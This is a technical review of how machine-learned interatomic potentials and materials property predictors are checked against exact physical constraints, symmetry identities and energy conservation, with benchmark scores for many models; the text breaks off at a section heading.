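# Checking machine-learning predictions of material properties against physical laws, chemical rules and experimental plausibility

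## What is being predicted and what counts as a check

Materials scientists use machine-learning models to predict properties such as binding energy, stiffness and thermal conductivity from a description of the atoms in a solid or molecule. These models are much faster than the usual alternative, quantum-mechanical calculation. Developers fit a model to a large set of known answers, then report its average error on answers they held back from the fitting. A model with a low average error can still make individual predictions that break a law of physics or describe a compound nobody could make. Researchers therefore also test predictions against physical laws, chemical rules and what a laboratory can produce.

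### Three kinds of model

A property predictor takes a chemical formula or a crystal structure (the repeating arrangement of atoms in a solid) and returns a property, which may be a single number, a tensor (a table of numbers that depend on direction, such as the elastic constants) or a whole curve, such as an absorption spectrum. *Generative and multimodal AI for materials prediction and design* (Liu, Anjah and colleagues, 2026) separates intrinsic properties, which follow mainly from composition and atomic arrangement, from extrinsic ones such as fracture toughness and fatigue life, which also depend on defects, grain structure and processing. Two samples with the same formula and crystal structure can differ in fatigue life, so there is no single correct value to predict from the structure alone.

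A learned potential predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the force on each one from their elements and positions. Moving the atoms slightly according to these forces, recomputing the forces and repeating simulates how the atoms move over time (molecular dynamics). The first learned potentials appeared almost two decades ago, according to *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026). Universal potentials, which cover most of the periodic table and which users apply without retraining, are much more recent.

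Generative models instead output new crystals, sometimes with a requested property. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) gives MatterGen, which designs inorganic crystals, as a recent example. Many generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a structure is left.

Researchers often use these kinds of prediction in sequence. *Robust and Efficient AI Frameworks for Scalable Material Design and Property Prediction* (2026) describes a typical pipeline in which researchers generate or screen around 10,000 candidates and then assess them with a pre-trained property predictor. The predictor's errors therefore affect which candidates researchers examine further. If nobody has made a crystal or calculated its properties, there is no known value to check the prediction against.

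### Density functional theory and the training data

Most of the known answers come from density functional theory (DFT). In principle, the behaviour of a material follows from the Schrödinger equation for all its electrons at once, but the computation needed to solve it rises steeply with their number. DFT works instead with the electron density, the average number of electrons in each small region of space. Kaplan, Levy and Perdew (2022), in *Predictive Power of the Exact Constraints and Appropriate Norms*, explain that the theory is exact in principle, but that one part of the energy has to be approximated. This part is the exchange-correlation energy, which accounts for the ways electrons avoid one another. It is calculated from the density using an approximate rule called a functional. For six small test molecules, the simplest functional misjudges the energy needed to pull the molecule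 apart into atoms by 3.3 electronvolts (eV) on average, while good later ones misjudge it by 0.1 to 0.6 eV.

The potential energy surface is the energy of a set of atoms as a function of the positions of their nuclei, with the nuclei held fixed for each calculation. Its valleys are stable arrangements, and the passes between them are barriers to a reaction or a change of structure. The force on an atom is the downhill slope of this surface, F = −∂E/∂x for each coordinate x. Stress is the change in energy per unit volume as the crystal is stretched or sheared, divided by the strain in the limit of small strain. Because force and stress are both slopes of the same energy, they cannot vary independently of it, and many of the strictest checks rely on this.

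Developers fit learned potentials to DFT energies, forces and stresses from public datasets. *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes the training data for M3GNet, an early universal potential. The data cover 62,783 compounds of 89 elements from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystals. Nearly all the data come from calculations with one functional, PBE, with a correction for compounds that contain transition metals. In *Hierarchical universal open structure dataset for atomistic modeling*, Chorna, Malosso and colleagues (2026) have since gathered almost 1.7 billion structures from more than a thousand references, including the large collections Alexandria, OMat24 and OMol25. They kept the atomic positions but discarded every energy and force, because they judged it essentially impossible to make values from different DFT settings consistent.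 They also flagged under 0.02% of the structures because their atoms are so close together that the geometry is probably a clerical error.

Gaps in the training data lead to errors in the models' predictions. *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* (2026) reports that M3GNet and MACE-MP-0, another early universal potential, systematically underestimate energies and forces and have difficulty with the energies of surfaces, since their training structures were largely bulk crystals.

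### What a failure proves

An exact constraint is a property that every physically correct prediction must have. For example, rotating an isolated molecule or exchanging two of its carbon atoms cannot change its energy. If a model returns two different energies, it is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the correct energy. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) built fourteen tests on this principle in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*. They argue that the tests provide a common scale, because a target that holds for all matter applies equally to a model of inorganic crystals and a model of organic molecules. However, a failed test does not identify the cause of the error. When a model's forces disagree with the slope of its energy, at least one of the two is wrong, but the mismatch alone does not show which, or how much the error will affect a calculated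 melting point.

An empirical rule is a weaker check, because most known materials follow it but some real ones break it. Under charge neutrality, the standard example, the charges in a formula should add up to zero when each element is given one of its common ionic charges (its oxidation states), as they do for sodium chloride. Brass is a real material, but it has no such charges to balance. A generated formula that breaks the rule is suspect, but discarding every such formula would lose some real materials. Screening by energy above hull, the energy per atom that a compound would release by decomposing into its most stable competitors, also becomes a rule with exceptions once someone fixes a cut-off. Liu and colleagues regard it as a useful first check but a rough proxy for whether a compound can be made.

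A reference comparison checks a prediction against a DFT result or a measurement. Unlike the other kinds of check, it can show that a value is close to the right one for a particular material, but errors in the reference make it less reliable. *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?* (Kuryla, Berger and colleagues, 2025) measured such errors in DFT forces. Without an external field, the forces on all the atoms of a structure must sum to zero. In the part of the molecular dataset ANI-1x with the supposedly better settings, only 0.1% of the structures met this condition to within 1 meV/Å per atom (1 meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, and 1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre). The researchers then recalculated a thousand structures from each of four datasets, using the same functional and tighter numerical settings. The stored forces differed from the recalculated ones by 1.7 meV/Å in the best dataset,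 SPICE, and by 33.2 meV/Å in ANI-1x.

Reported force errors for general-purpose potentials are tens of meV/Å, sometimes as low as 10, so much of a model's apparent error on ANI-1x could come from errors in the test data. Some crystal data have the same problem. In one subset of OMat24, drawn from simulations at 1,000 kelvin, 65% of structures exceeded the threshold. Kuryla and colleagues traced this to a convergence setting that was too loose.

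Their work also shows that a structure can pass the net-force check and still have inaccurate forces, because errors in individual forces may cancel in the sum. Many structures with a tiny net force still had force errors above 1 meV/Å. With a newer version of one DFT program, the net forces practically vanished, but switching off one of the program's approximations still shifted individual force components by up to several meV/Å. These are all numerical errors within a given functional. The functional also has its own error relative to nature, and a model that reproduced its DFT data perfectly would reproduce that error too.

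### The precedent in density functional theory

Judging a method by exact constraints began in DFT, before universal potentials existed. Nobody can write down the exact exchange-correlation functional in usable form, but theorists have proved about twenty of its properties. For example, if every distance in an electron cloud is halved, the exchange part of the energy must double. Kaplan and colleagues count 17 constraints that a functional can satisfy if it uses only information from the neighbourhood of each point in space. *Strongly Constrained and Appropriately Normed Semilocal Density Functional* (2015) introduced SCAN, the first functional of this type to satisfy all the constraints then known to be achievable.

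Constraints are meant to help a functional extrapolate. Kaplan and colleagues argue that a functional that satisfies more of them predicts better across the wide range of possible systems, whereas one fitted to bonded molecules and solids interpolates between its examples and may fail on systems unlike them. The same concern applies, perhaps more strongly, to a neural network with millions of parameters.

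The published evidence partly supports this. *Examining the Impact of Local Condition Violations on Energy Computations in DFT* (2024) presents an index of how badly a functional violates such conditions, averaged over a molecule's electron density, and finds that errors in total and relative energies are related to it. *The difference between molecules and materials* (2023) argues that enforcing conditions at every point in space is typically excessive, though a few well-chosen conditions can replace reference data for materials. *COACH* (2026) searches the 17 constraints for those its functional can satisfy without degrading its chemical predictions, and acknowledges that there may be a trade-off between satisfying constraints and predicting chemistry accurately. Satisfying constraints therefore seems to be evidence about a functional's behaviour outside the fitted range, while accuracy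 inside that range needs separate evidence.

Kaplan and colleagues omit from their list the constraint that the energy stays the same when the whole system moves or rotates, because any functional satisfies it trivially. A neural network that takes raw coordinates as input does not satisfy it automatically, so this constraint is among the first things to test.

### Automatic checks in OpenKIM

Routine checking of this kind began for potentials in December 2017, when OpenKIM, an online repository of conventional and learned interatomic models, started running verification checks on the models it holds. OpenKIM's *New "Verification Checks" ensure interatomic model coding integrity* (2017) lists the first eight. Several test exact constraints. Energy and forces must not change when two atoms of the same element trade places, they must respond correctly when the whole structure is shifted, rotated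 or inverted, and the forces must agree with numerical derivatives of the energy. Another check covers periodic boundaries, which let a small cell represent an infinite crystal. One requires the energy of two atoms, and its slope, to vary continuously with their separation. The last two are software tests, for memory leaks and for whether a model supports the elements its developers list.

OpenKIM reports the results of verification checks, which cover a model's integrity, separately from its accuracy. *The OpenKIM Processing Pipeline* (2020) defines a "Test" as a program that computes a material property, and the pipeline automatically pairs both Tests and verification checks with compatible models. OpenKIM's *Introduction to Verification Checks* classes the checks as mandatory, consistency or informational, and each gets either a letter grade from A to F or a pass or fail. A model can therefore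 get top grades on its verification checks and still predict a lattice constant poorly.

OpenKIM is still adding checks. *Two new Verification Checks for KIM Portable Models released* (2026) announced two in April, and another followed in May. *KIM Quarterly Update (January 2026)* announced the addition of MACE-MP-0 to the repository that month, so the checks now extend to universal potentials. Scale becomes an issue for these models because the two-atom check covers every pair of elements, which makes 4,005 pairs for a model of 89 elements.

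### How a violation becomes a number

OpenKIM's force check shows the arithmetic in full. Tadmor, in *vc-forces-numerical-derivative*, reports its result for a copper–zirconium potential. The program cuts a block of 32 atoms from a crystal at the potential's own preferred spacing and displaces the atoms at random. For each atom and direction it reads the force from the model, then shifts the atom slightly back and forth and works out the slope of the energy. The residual is

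|F_model − F_numerical| / max(|F_numerical|, ε)

where ε, about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, is the relative precision of ordinary double-precision arithmetic and prevents division by zero. The program repeats this for pure copper, pure zirconium and a mixture, and the worst residual of all was 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The grade depends on log₁₀(residual/ε), which is 6.3 here. An A runs up to 7.5, a B to 10, a C to 12.5 and a D to 15. An A means that force and slope agree to within about seven parts in a billion, and an F means that they differ by more than 22%. Physics fixes the target at zero, but the tolerance is a human choice, and a model with forces 10% off would still get a D. Hänseroth and Dreßler replace the bands with a smooth score, exp(−d/λ), where d is the deviation from the exact target and λ is a scale that they set for each test. A deviation equal to λ scores 0.37, so the choice of λ is also a judgement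 about how much error matters.

No computed residual reaches exactly zero, even for a perfect model. A numerical slope comes from a difference such as [E(x+h) − E(x−h)]/2h. A large step h makes the estimate inaccurate because the surface curves between the two points. If h is small, the two energies are nearly equal, so their difference is mostly rounding error, and dividing by h magnifies it. The best step lies between these extremes and gives the smallest achievable residual, called the numerical floor. Many learned potentials run in single precision, with about seven significant digits, and for them Hänseroth and Dreßler had to widen the step from 0.0010 to 0.0106 Å.

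To measure the floor, they ran the same tests on the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula for the attraction and repulsion between two atoms, whose forces are exact slopes of its energy. When they compared forces with energy slopes for silicon, the residual was 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ eV/Å in double precision and 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ eV/Å in single precision. A residual of 5 × 10⁻⁴ eV/Å therefore can't be distinguished from numerical error in a single-precision model, but it is about 150 times the floor in a double-precision one. A single-precision model is also unlikely to earn an A on OpenKIM's scale, because rounding error alone exceeds the seven parts in a billion allowed.

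A broken exact constraint therefore proves an error only if the residual clearly exceeds the floor. Tadmor's program is cautious about this, perhaps too cautious. According to the code in Tadmor (2019), it estimates each slope with four different choices of step and keeps the estimate closest to the model's own force. It also ignores components whose estimated uncertainty is abnormally large. Both decisions favour the model. According to the code's comments, sudden jumps in the energy could lead to wrong conclusions about the forces. According to the printed report, a low grade may reflect wrong forces, a rough surface or lost precision.

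### Constraints built in and constraints learned

A developer can build a constraint into a model's architecture or have the model learn it in training. If the energy depends only on the distances between atoms, rotating the structure cannot change it, because rotation preserves those distances. If the program computes forces by differentiating the energy, the forces are conservative, meaning they do no net work around a closed path. To have the model learn these constraints instead, the developer can add rotated copies of the training structures, or predict forces as a separate output (a direct-force model) and rely on the data to keep them consistent with the energy.

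When a constraint is built into the model, the residual should be at the numerical floor, and anything higher points to a programming fault or lost precision, the kind of defect OpenKIM set out to find. When the constraint is learned, the residual measures how much of the physics the model has learned, but only for the structures tested, so a small residual on one cluster of atoms doesn't guarantee a small one on another.

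One reason to let a model learn a physical law instead of building it in is speed. A direct-force model skips the differentiation and needs less computation at every step, and Hänseroth and Dreßler accept that this can make it the rational choice for high-throughput screening. The other reason comes from a dispute over method, which Creed and colleagues trace to Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the argument that general methods with more computing power eventually beat hand-built structure. Others reply that symmetries and conservation laws are true in physics, so building them in loses no generality. Creed and colleagues leave the question open. Part of it can at least be tested by measuring residuals, because the same test applies however a model reached its answer.

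Neither route has any bearing on whether a model has the chemistry right. The Lennard-Jones potential has all of these properties built in and scores 0.99 out of 1 across Hänseroth and Dreßler's whole suite, yet they call it a poor description of any real material.

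## Symmetry tests: rotation, reflection and choice of unit cell

The energy of a crystal does not depend on the crystal's orientation or on which repeating unit we use to describe it. Symmetry tests measure how closely a model's predictions follow this rule, whether its developers built the symmetry in or relied on training.

### The identities

Let R stand for the positions of all the atoms, E(R) for the energy, F_i(R) for the force on atom i, and Q for a rotation. Then

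E(QR) = E(R) and F_i(QR) = Q F_i(R).

The energy is invariant, meaning that it stays the same, and the forces are equivariant, meaning that they rotate with the structure. A force that points from one atom towards its neighbour still points towards that neighbour after the rotation. Both equations also hold when Q is a reflection or an inversion, which reverses the sign of every coordinate. Exchanging two atoms of the same element (a permutation) also leaves the energy unchanged.

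Crystals allow further tests, because many different unit cells (the blocks that repeat to fill space) describe the same crystal. If the edges of a cell are the vectors a₁, a₂ and a₃, then a₁ + a₂, a₂ and a₃ give a skewed cell of the same crystal, and a model must return the same energy, forces and stress for both. The energy must also be extensive, meaning that a supercell made of n copies of the cell has n times the energy. The forces on each copy and the stress must stay the same. Shifting all the atoms together through the cell must also leave the energy, forces and stress unchanged.

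Developers could in principle teach a model any of these symmetries by training it on transformed copies of each structure, but some symmetries need far more copies than others. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates the numbers by assuming that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves about 0.1 Å. An atom 4 Å from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere of area 4π(4 Å)², which holds about 20,000 patches 0.1 Å wide, so rotation needs about 20,000 copies. Reordering 30 neighbours would need 30! copies, more than 10³², while sliding atoms through a cell 10 Å wide would need about a million and inversion would need two. Almost every modern potential therefore builds in permutation and translation, while several recent ones leave rotation to the training data. Some that build in rotation leave out inversion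 because including it requires more computation.

### How the fourteen-test suite scores a model

The widest set of results comes from the suite that Hänseroth and Dreßler published in October 2026 and applied to 64 pretrained potentials. Of its fourteen tests, five concern symmetry and its consequences, five check that energy, forces and stress agree with one another, three check that simulated atoms share heat as statistical mechanics requires, and one checks that the energy varies smoothly as a bond stretches. Each test converts a deviation d into a score exp(−d/λ). The test structures are small, and each contains one of ten elements: lithium, beryllium, boron, carbon, sodium, magnesium, aluminium, silicon, phosphorus or sulphur. Every model is tested on the same structures, and its score on each test is the average over the ten elements. A full run takes a median of 24 minutes on one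 workstation.

The Lennard-Jones potential is the control. Its deviations on the tests of exact identities lie between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and its overall score is 0.99 rather than 1 only because the three heat-sharing tests rely on short simulations with some statistical noise. Hänseroth and Dreßler also damaged the control on purpose to check whether the tests would detect the damage. In one trial they added a small energy term tied to a fixed direction in space. The total energy of their 13-atom cluster happened to stay constant under rotation, to within 10⁻¹⁵, but the forces no longer turned with the cluster, and the score fell to zero. A different added term that respected rotation scored 1.000, although its energy error was nearly four times larger. The score therefore does not depend on accuracy, as is right for a symmetry test, and the test has to examine forces as well as energies.

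All 64 potentials have small reported errors on held-out data, but their overall scores range from 0.95, for a version of MACE, to 0.01, for ORB-v2. The overall score is the geometric mean of fourteen test scores (the fourteenth root of their product), so one score near zero lowers it far more than it would lower an ordinary average. PET-OAM-XL, a potential from the Swiss university EPFL, scores above 0.9 on eight of the tests but 0.000 on rotation. Its ordinary average is 0.75, and its geometric mean is 0.11.

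How far one failed test lowers the geometric mean depends partly on the minimum score allowed. Hänseroth and Dreßler raise any score below 10⁻¹² to that value so that one failure doesn't make the product exactly zero. PET-OAM-XL's thirteen scores other than rotation have a geometric mean of about 0.76. With a minimum of 10⁻³, its overall score would be about 0.47. A low overall score is therefore good evidence that a model failed a test outright, but we need the separate tests to judge how badly it will behave in use.

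### Rotation

For the rotation test, the program applies eight random rotations to the 13-atom cluster and records the average change in energy, in meV, and the average mismatch in the forces, in meV/Å. The score is exp(−s), where s is the sum of the two numbers. This scale is strict, since a model whose forces shift by 10 meV/Å when the cluster turns scores 0.00005, although general-purpose potentials commonly have force errors at least that large anyway. The score reaches its floor of 10⁻¹² when s is about 28, and PET-OAM-XL's overall score is what a rotation score at the floor would give. The error is far above rounding error, but the forces could shift by 20 meV/Å or by much more, and the score does not distinguish these cases.

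### Reflection

Some models handle every rotation correctly but treat a structure and its mirror image differently. To isolate this fault, Hänseroth and Dreßler use a crystal of four atoms in a rectangular cell with three unequal edges along x, y and z. Its space group, the operations that leave the crystal unchanged, is Pmm2, which contains a half-turn about the z axis and two mirrors, one that reverses x and another that reverses y.

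Together, these operations force all three shear stresses to be zero. A shear stress such as σ_xy tends to change the angle between the x and y edges. The half-turn reverses both x and y, which changes the sign of σ_xz and σ_yz. Since the crystal looks the same afterwards, each of these must equal its own negative, so it must be zero. The half-turn leaves σ_xy unchanged because its sign flips twice. Only the mirrors, which reverse x or y alone, force σ_xy to be zero. A model that respects rotation but ignores reflection will therefore get σ_xz and σ_yz right but may get σ_xy wrong. If σ_xz and σ_yz are also wrong, the fault is not confined to reflection.

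The score comes from two evaluations, one of the crystal and one of its inverted copy. A correct stress is the same for both, because inversion reverses both of the axes that label each component and the two signs cancel. The program averages the two stresses and calculates the discrepancy as the distance between the original stress and the average, divided by the size of the average. Here λ is 0.001, so a discrepancy of a tenth of a percent lowers the score to 0.37. In a trial, Hänseroth and Dreßler added a false σ_xy to the Lennard-Jones stress and left the energies and forces exact, and the potential scored zero. The false part of σ_xy was 0.45 of the total stress, compared with about 10⁻¹⁸ for the two controls.

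False shear like this matters in simulations with a variable cell, where the cell's edges and angles respond to the stress. A σ_xy that should be zero pushes the angle between x and y in the same direction at every step, so a rectangular cell slowly tilts. Averaging the stresses of the original and inverted crystals also removes this error. Because of the mirrors, the inverted crystal is the original after a half-turn about x, so a model that respects rotation must give it the opposite σ_xy, and the two values cancel to within rounding error. Averaging takes two evaluations instead of one. If the model does not respect rotation either, the cancellation may be incomplete.

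### Supercells, skewed cells and relabelled atoms

One test covers the remaining identities. The program compares the Pmm2 crystal with four other descriptions of it: the skewed cell above, a 2 × 2 × 2 supercell, the same cell with all atoms shifted together to 16 positions along a path through it, and a random relabelling of the atoms. It scales the differences as in the rotation test, using the energy per atom. When Hänseroth and Dreßler made the Lennard-Jones energy depend on a fixed grid in space, the shift, supercell and skewed-cell checks all failed clearly, while the difference under relabelling stayed at 10⁻¹⁴, as it should have.

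A model that fails these tests gives the same crystal different energies per atom depending on how its structure is described, which can change how compounds rank by energy.

### Results by model family

The scores of ten of the 64 models, from Hänseroth and Dreßler, show how independent the three tests are:

| Model | Rotation | Reflection | Cell and labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
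| GRACE-2L-OAM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MatterSim-v1 (1M) | 0.901 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| DPA-4-Pro | 0.994 | 0.035 | 0.999 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | 0.919 | 0.148 | 0.942 |
| UMA-S-1p2 | 0.913 | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| M3GNet | 0.980 | 0.526 | 0.292 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 0.000 | 0.301 | 0.996 |
| ORB-v3 (conservative) | 0.000 | 0.422 | 0.370 |
| AllScaIP (conserving) | 0.000 | not applicable | 0.149 |

MACE, GRACE, NEP, NequIP, Allegro and SevenNet have rotational symmetry built in and score about 0.98 or higher on rotation, while PET, ORB and AllScaIP rely on training to learn it and score practically zero.

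The reflection results do not follow that division. DPA-4-Pro passes the rotation test but fails the reflection test, on which the UMA models score between 0.13 and 0.18. The reflection scale is strict. DPA-4-Pro's score of 0.035 corresponds to an average discrepancy of at least 0.3% of the stress, though a small systematic error can matter more than a larger random one. Hänseroth and Dreßler conclude from the mixed results that training on a large dataset can teach a model reflection symmetry but does not reliably do so. Teaching it takes only one reflected copy of each structure, so the failures probably have more to do with developers' priorities than with any difficulty in learning the symmetry.

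The third column shows faults of several kinds. MACE and GRACE compute each atom's energy from its surroundings within a fixed distance, so enlarging the cell does not change those energies. AllScaIP connects every atom in the cell to every other, so a cell with eight times as many atoms gives it a different input. M3GNet also uses only nearby atoms and should pass. Hänseroth and Dreßler suspect that its failure comes from the code that lists each atom's neighbours in a skewed cell, which would be a software fault rather than a flaw in the model's design. UMA-S-1p2 scores 0.000 where the earlier UMA-S-1p1 scored 0.974, so a pass by one version does not guarantee that the next will pass.

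Comparing families is complicated because the 14 potentials that can run in double precision all belong to the MACE and DPA families. Their median overall score is 0.91, against 0.71 for the 50 single-precision models, and it is unclear from the data how much of that gap comes from numerical precision and how much from model design. Rounding may partly explain why MatterSim scores only 0.90 on rotation, since that model describes atoms by quantities that rotation leaves unchanged. Rounding cannot explain the scores of zero, because GRACE and NequIP also run in single precision and score 0.99 or more on the same test.

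### Does a learned symmetry do harm?

PET and its relatives appear more usable in simulations than their zeros on rotation might suggest. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured the rotation error of a PET model in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*. They rotated each structure through a grid of orientations, turned every prediction back to the starting orientation and took the standard deviation, which is zero for an exactly symmetric model. The median ratio of this error to the model's ordinary error was 10% for energies, 31% for directly predicted forces and 26% for directly predicted stresses. The model learned directional behaviour in jumps. For roughly the first 20 passes through the training data, the force predictions behaved mostly like plain numbers with no direction, then abruptly became directional. The direction-dependent part of the stress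 appeared only around pass 200.

A symmetry error smaller than the model's ordinary error could still distort results if it were always in the same direction. Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024), in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, looked for such distortions in water, using a PET model trained on 1,593 structures of bulk water in random orientations. The clearest fault appeared in a single molecule in vacuum, a case far from anything in the training data. The axis of rotation of an isolated molecule should stay fixed, but in the simulation it wandered because the predicted energy depended slightly on orientation, which produced a false torque. The molecule also slightly favoured certain orientations.

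In the liquid, Langer and colleagues found almost no preferred orientation over a nanosecond with 512 molecules at 300 kelvin, and the molecules diffused at the same rate whether or not the researchers averaged the predictions over a grid of rotations. In ice, they tested whether the model could rank arrangements of hydrogen atoms whose energies differ by only 0.3 meV per molecule. Averaging shifted the relative energies by about 0.02 meV. The researchers add that their results are specific to PET and to these systems, and that no amount of testing rules out rare cases of grossly wrong behaviour.

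Crystals are a harder case because their symmetry is exact and other software relies on it. Bigi and colleagues tested titanium in its body-centred cubic form, which is stable only at high temperature. Symmetry makes every force in this structure zero, so an exactly symmetric model would leave it unchanged. PET-OAM's small asymmetries pushed the crystal out of this structure, and it settled near a different, locally stable one. The researchers consider this benign and perhaps useful, because it moves a calculation away from an unstable structure. They also relaxed 256,963 crystals, moving the atoms until the forces nearly vanished. With forces derived from the energy, 70% of the crystals kept their initial symmetry to within 0.01 Å and 88% to within 0.1 Å. With directly predicted forces, the shares were 16% and 81%. An automated workflow that identifies symmetry with a tight tolerance would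 misclassify many of these crystals. Bigi and colleagues recommend a looser tolerance or averaging over rotations.

PET-OAM-XL does well on accuracy despite having no built-in rotational symmetry. In February 2026 NCCR MARVEL's *A new reference model for machine-learning–driven materials discovery* (2026) announced that the model had reached first place on Matbench Discovery, a public leaderboard. The leaderboard's combined score gives half the weight to picking out stable crystals, 40% to thermal conductivity and 10% to relaxed geometry. The entry used predictions averaged over a grid of rotations, although according to Bigi and colleagues this made a significant difference only to the geometry. By late November 2026 the model had slipped to eighth, with 0.898 against 0.913 for the leader. The gap is small, but PET-OAM-XL uses 730 million adjustable parameters and the leader 99 million.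 Among the models now above it, Prophet, EquFlashV2 and EquiformerV3 score between 0.95 and 0.98 on the rotation test.

Researchers disagree about whether building symmetry into a model still helps as models grow. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures and found that error falls roughly as C^(−γ), where C is the computation used. The exponent γ was larger for networks with more symmetry built in, so their advantage grew with scale. Adding a penalty for asymmetry during training did not give the same benefit. Averaging over rotations at prediction time reduced the error by a constant factor but did not change γ. These results are direct evidence against the view that a large enough model will learn its symmetries without any disadvantage.

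Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study doesn't settle the matter for PET, because its unconstrained network was a basic one. PET is a transformer (the type of network behind language models), and they had trouble training transformers stably at scale. They also limited model size to what fits on one graphics processor. Bigi and colleagues agree that PET needs more passes through the data than symmetric models do, but they find that this is largely offset because each step takes less computation. Neither group has compared PET with a symmetric model over a wide range of computing budgets. The evidence that broken symmetry is harmless comes from the Lausanne laboratory that develops PET and covers only that design, so it may not carry over to ORB or AllScaIP.

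Hänseroth and Dreßler suggest training on rotated copies as an easy remedy for a poor rotation score, but PET's developers already do that, and its scores were still zero. Correcting predictions at the time of use looks more promising. Langer and colleagues applied the averaged prediction only at every tenth step of a simulation, and also tried rotating the structure at random before each step so that no direction stays favoured. Rotation errors are also easy to check, since anyone can rotate a structure and compare the predictions. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025) found in *The dark side of the forces* that forces that fail to conserve energy are much harder to monitor and correct.

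## Energy conservation tests on predicted forces

Any set of forces on a single arrangement of atoms could be the slope of some energy, so a test of energy conservation has to compare predictions at several arrangements or compare the forces with the model's predicted energy.

### Why forces must come from one energy

The total energy of an isolated group of atoms is its kinetic energy plus its potential energy E. When atoms at positions x move with velocities v, the forces change the kinetic energy at the rate F·v, and the potential energy changes at the rate (∂E/∂x)·v. These changes cancel for every motion only if F = −∂E/∂x. If F differs from this, the total energy can change even though the atoms are isolated. Such a force can also do net work around a closed path, although E returns to its starting value.

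A conservative model meets this condition by differentiating its energy. It runs the network forwards to get the energy, then works backwards through the same operations to get the slope of the energy with respect to each atomic position. In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi and colleagues report that this takes two to three times as much computation as predicting the forces directly. For 192 atoms of liquid water, their conservative PET model took 19.4 milliseconds per step and the direct version took 8.6. Training a conservative model takes about three times as much computation as training a direct one because it requires second derivatives of the energy, according to *Hessian-Informed Conformation Augmentation for Potential Energy Surface Curvature* (2026).

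Direct-force models have also achieved lower force errors than conservative models on several large benchmarks. For the water models, however, conservative forces had the lower error, at 18.6 meV/Å compared with 24.3 for direct forces. Bigi and colleagues attribute part of this difference to range. A directly predicted force depends only on the surroundings that the network takes into account for that atom. A force calculated by differentiating the energy also includes the atom's effect on its neighbours' energies, so it depends on atoms further away.

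Directly predicted forces also need not sum to zero. *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?* (2026) describes how the direct ORB-v3 models subtract any net force and, for isolated molecules, any net torque. These corrections do not make the forces conservative.

### The force Jacobian

Forces are conservative if they all come from one energy E. In that case, pushing atom 1 a small distance along x changes the y-force on atom 2 by the same amount as pushing atom 2 the same distance along y changes the x-force on atom 1, because both responses are given by the same second derivative of E. For N atoms, all such responses form a 3N × 3N matrix, the Jacobian J_ab = ∂F_a/∂R_b, which is therefore symmetric for conservative forces. According to *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026), a symmetric Jacobian also implies that smoothly varying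 forces are conservative, provided that every closed path in the region can shrink to a point without leaving it.

Bigi and colleagues measure the violation as

λ = ‖J_anti‖ / ‖J‖, where J_anti = (J − Jᵀ)/2

and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This λ runs from 0 for conservative forces to 1 for forces with no conservative part, and it has nothing to do with the scale λ in the scores of Hänseroth and Dreßler's suite.

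A particle in two dimensions shows what λ means. Let the force on it be

F = (−kx + ay, −ky − ax).

The terms in k are a spring that pulls the particle towards the origin, and the terms in a push it sideways, clockwise around the origin. The Jacobian has −k in both diagonal places, a in the upper right and −a in the lower left. Its antisymmetric part keeps only a and −a, so ‖J_anti‖ = √2·a and ‖J‖ = √2·√(k² + a²), which gives

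λ = a/√(k² + a²).

When the particle moves once around a circle of radius r, the spring force is always perpendicular to the path and does no work. The sideways force, of size ar, points along the path for the whole distance 2πr, so the work is 2πar² clockwise and −2πar² anticlockwise.

With k = 1 and a = 0.1, λ is 0.0995 and the work per clockwise circuit is 0.63r². A particle orbiting freely at radius r has total energy kr², so each clockwise circuit adds about 63% to its energy. At λ = 0.004 the gain would be about 2.5% per circuit. Anticlockwise motion loses energy at a similar rate, but most motions combine both, and the clockwise part grows until it dominates. In a real material the sideways forces vary from place to place and partly cancel, so the heating rate can't be calculated from λ alone.

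Bigi and colleagues computed λ for four models on a few structures of liquid water. It was 0.004 for their direct PET model, 0.015 for ORB-v2, 0.017 for EquiformerV2 and 0.032 for a simpler, less accurate direct model. The values are small because stiff short-range bonds dominate the Jacobian. For atoms about 6 Å apart, the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian was about as large as the Jacobian itself, so non-conservative forces probably affect slow collective motions more than λ suggests.

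Computing the full Jacobian J takes about 3N extra evaluations for N atoms. Hänseroth and Dreßler instead draw pairs of random directions u and w and compute w·Ju − u·Jw, which is zero for every pair if J is symmetric. Each pair takes four force evaluations, regardless of the number of atoms.

Their Maxwell–Betti test, named after a theorem of elasticity, actually makes the paired pushes for 12 random pairs of coordinates and averages the mismatch. In the two-dimensional example, the mismatch between x and y is 2a, or 0.2. When they added a similar swirling force to the Lennard-Jones potential and left its energy exact, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.41. Only the pairs that coupled x to y had a mismatch above the noise.

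### Work around a closed loop

Bigi and colleagues also measured the work directly by rotating and deforming one water molecule inside the liquid, with every other atom held still, and returning it to its starting position. The conservative models gave zero work to within machine precision. The direct models gave 15 meV for ORB-v2, 132 meV for PET, −241 meV for EquiformerV2 and −410 meV for the simpler model. The typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 26 meV, about a fifth of the PET error.

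ORB-v2's forces did the least work around this loop, even though its λ is nearly four times PET's. Energy gains and losses can cancel along one path and add up along another, and the choice of path is arbitrary. A clearly non-zero result proves that the forces are not conservative, but a small one is only weak evidence that they are.

### Forces and stress against the model's own energy

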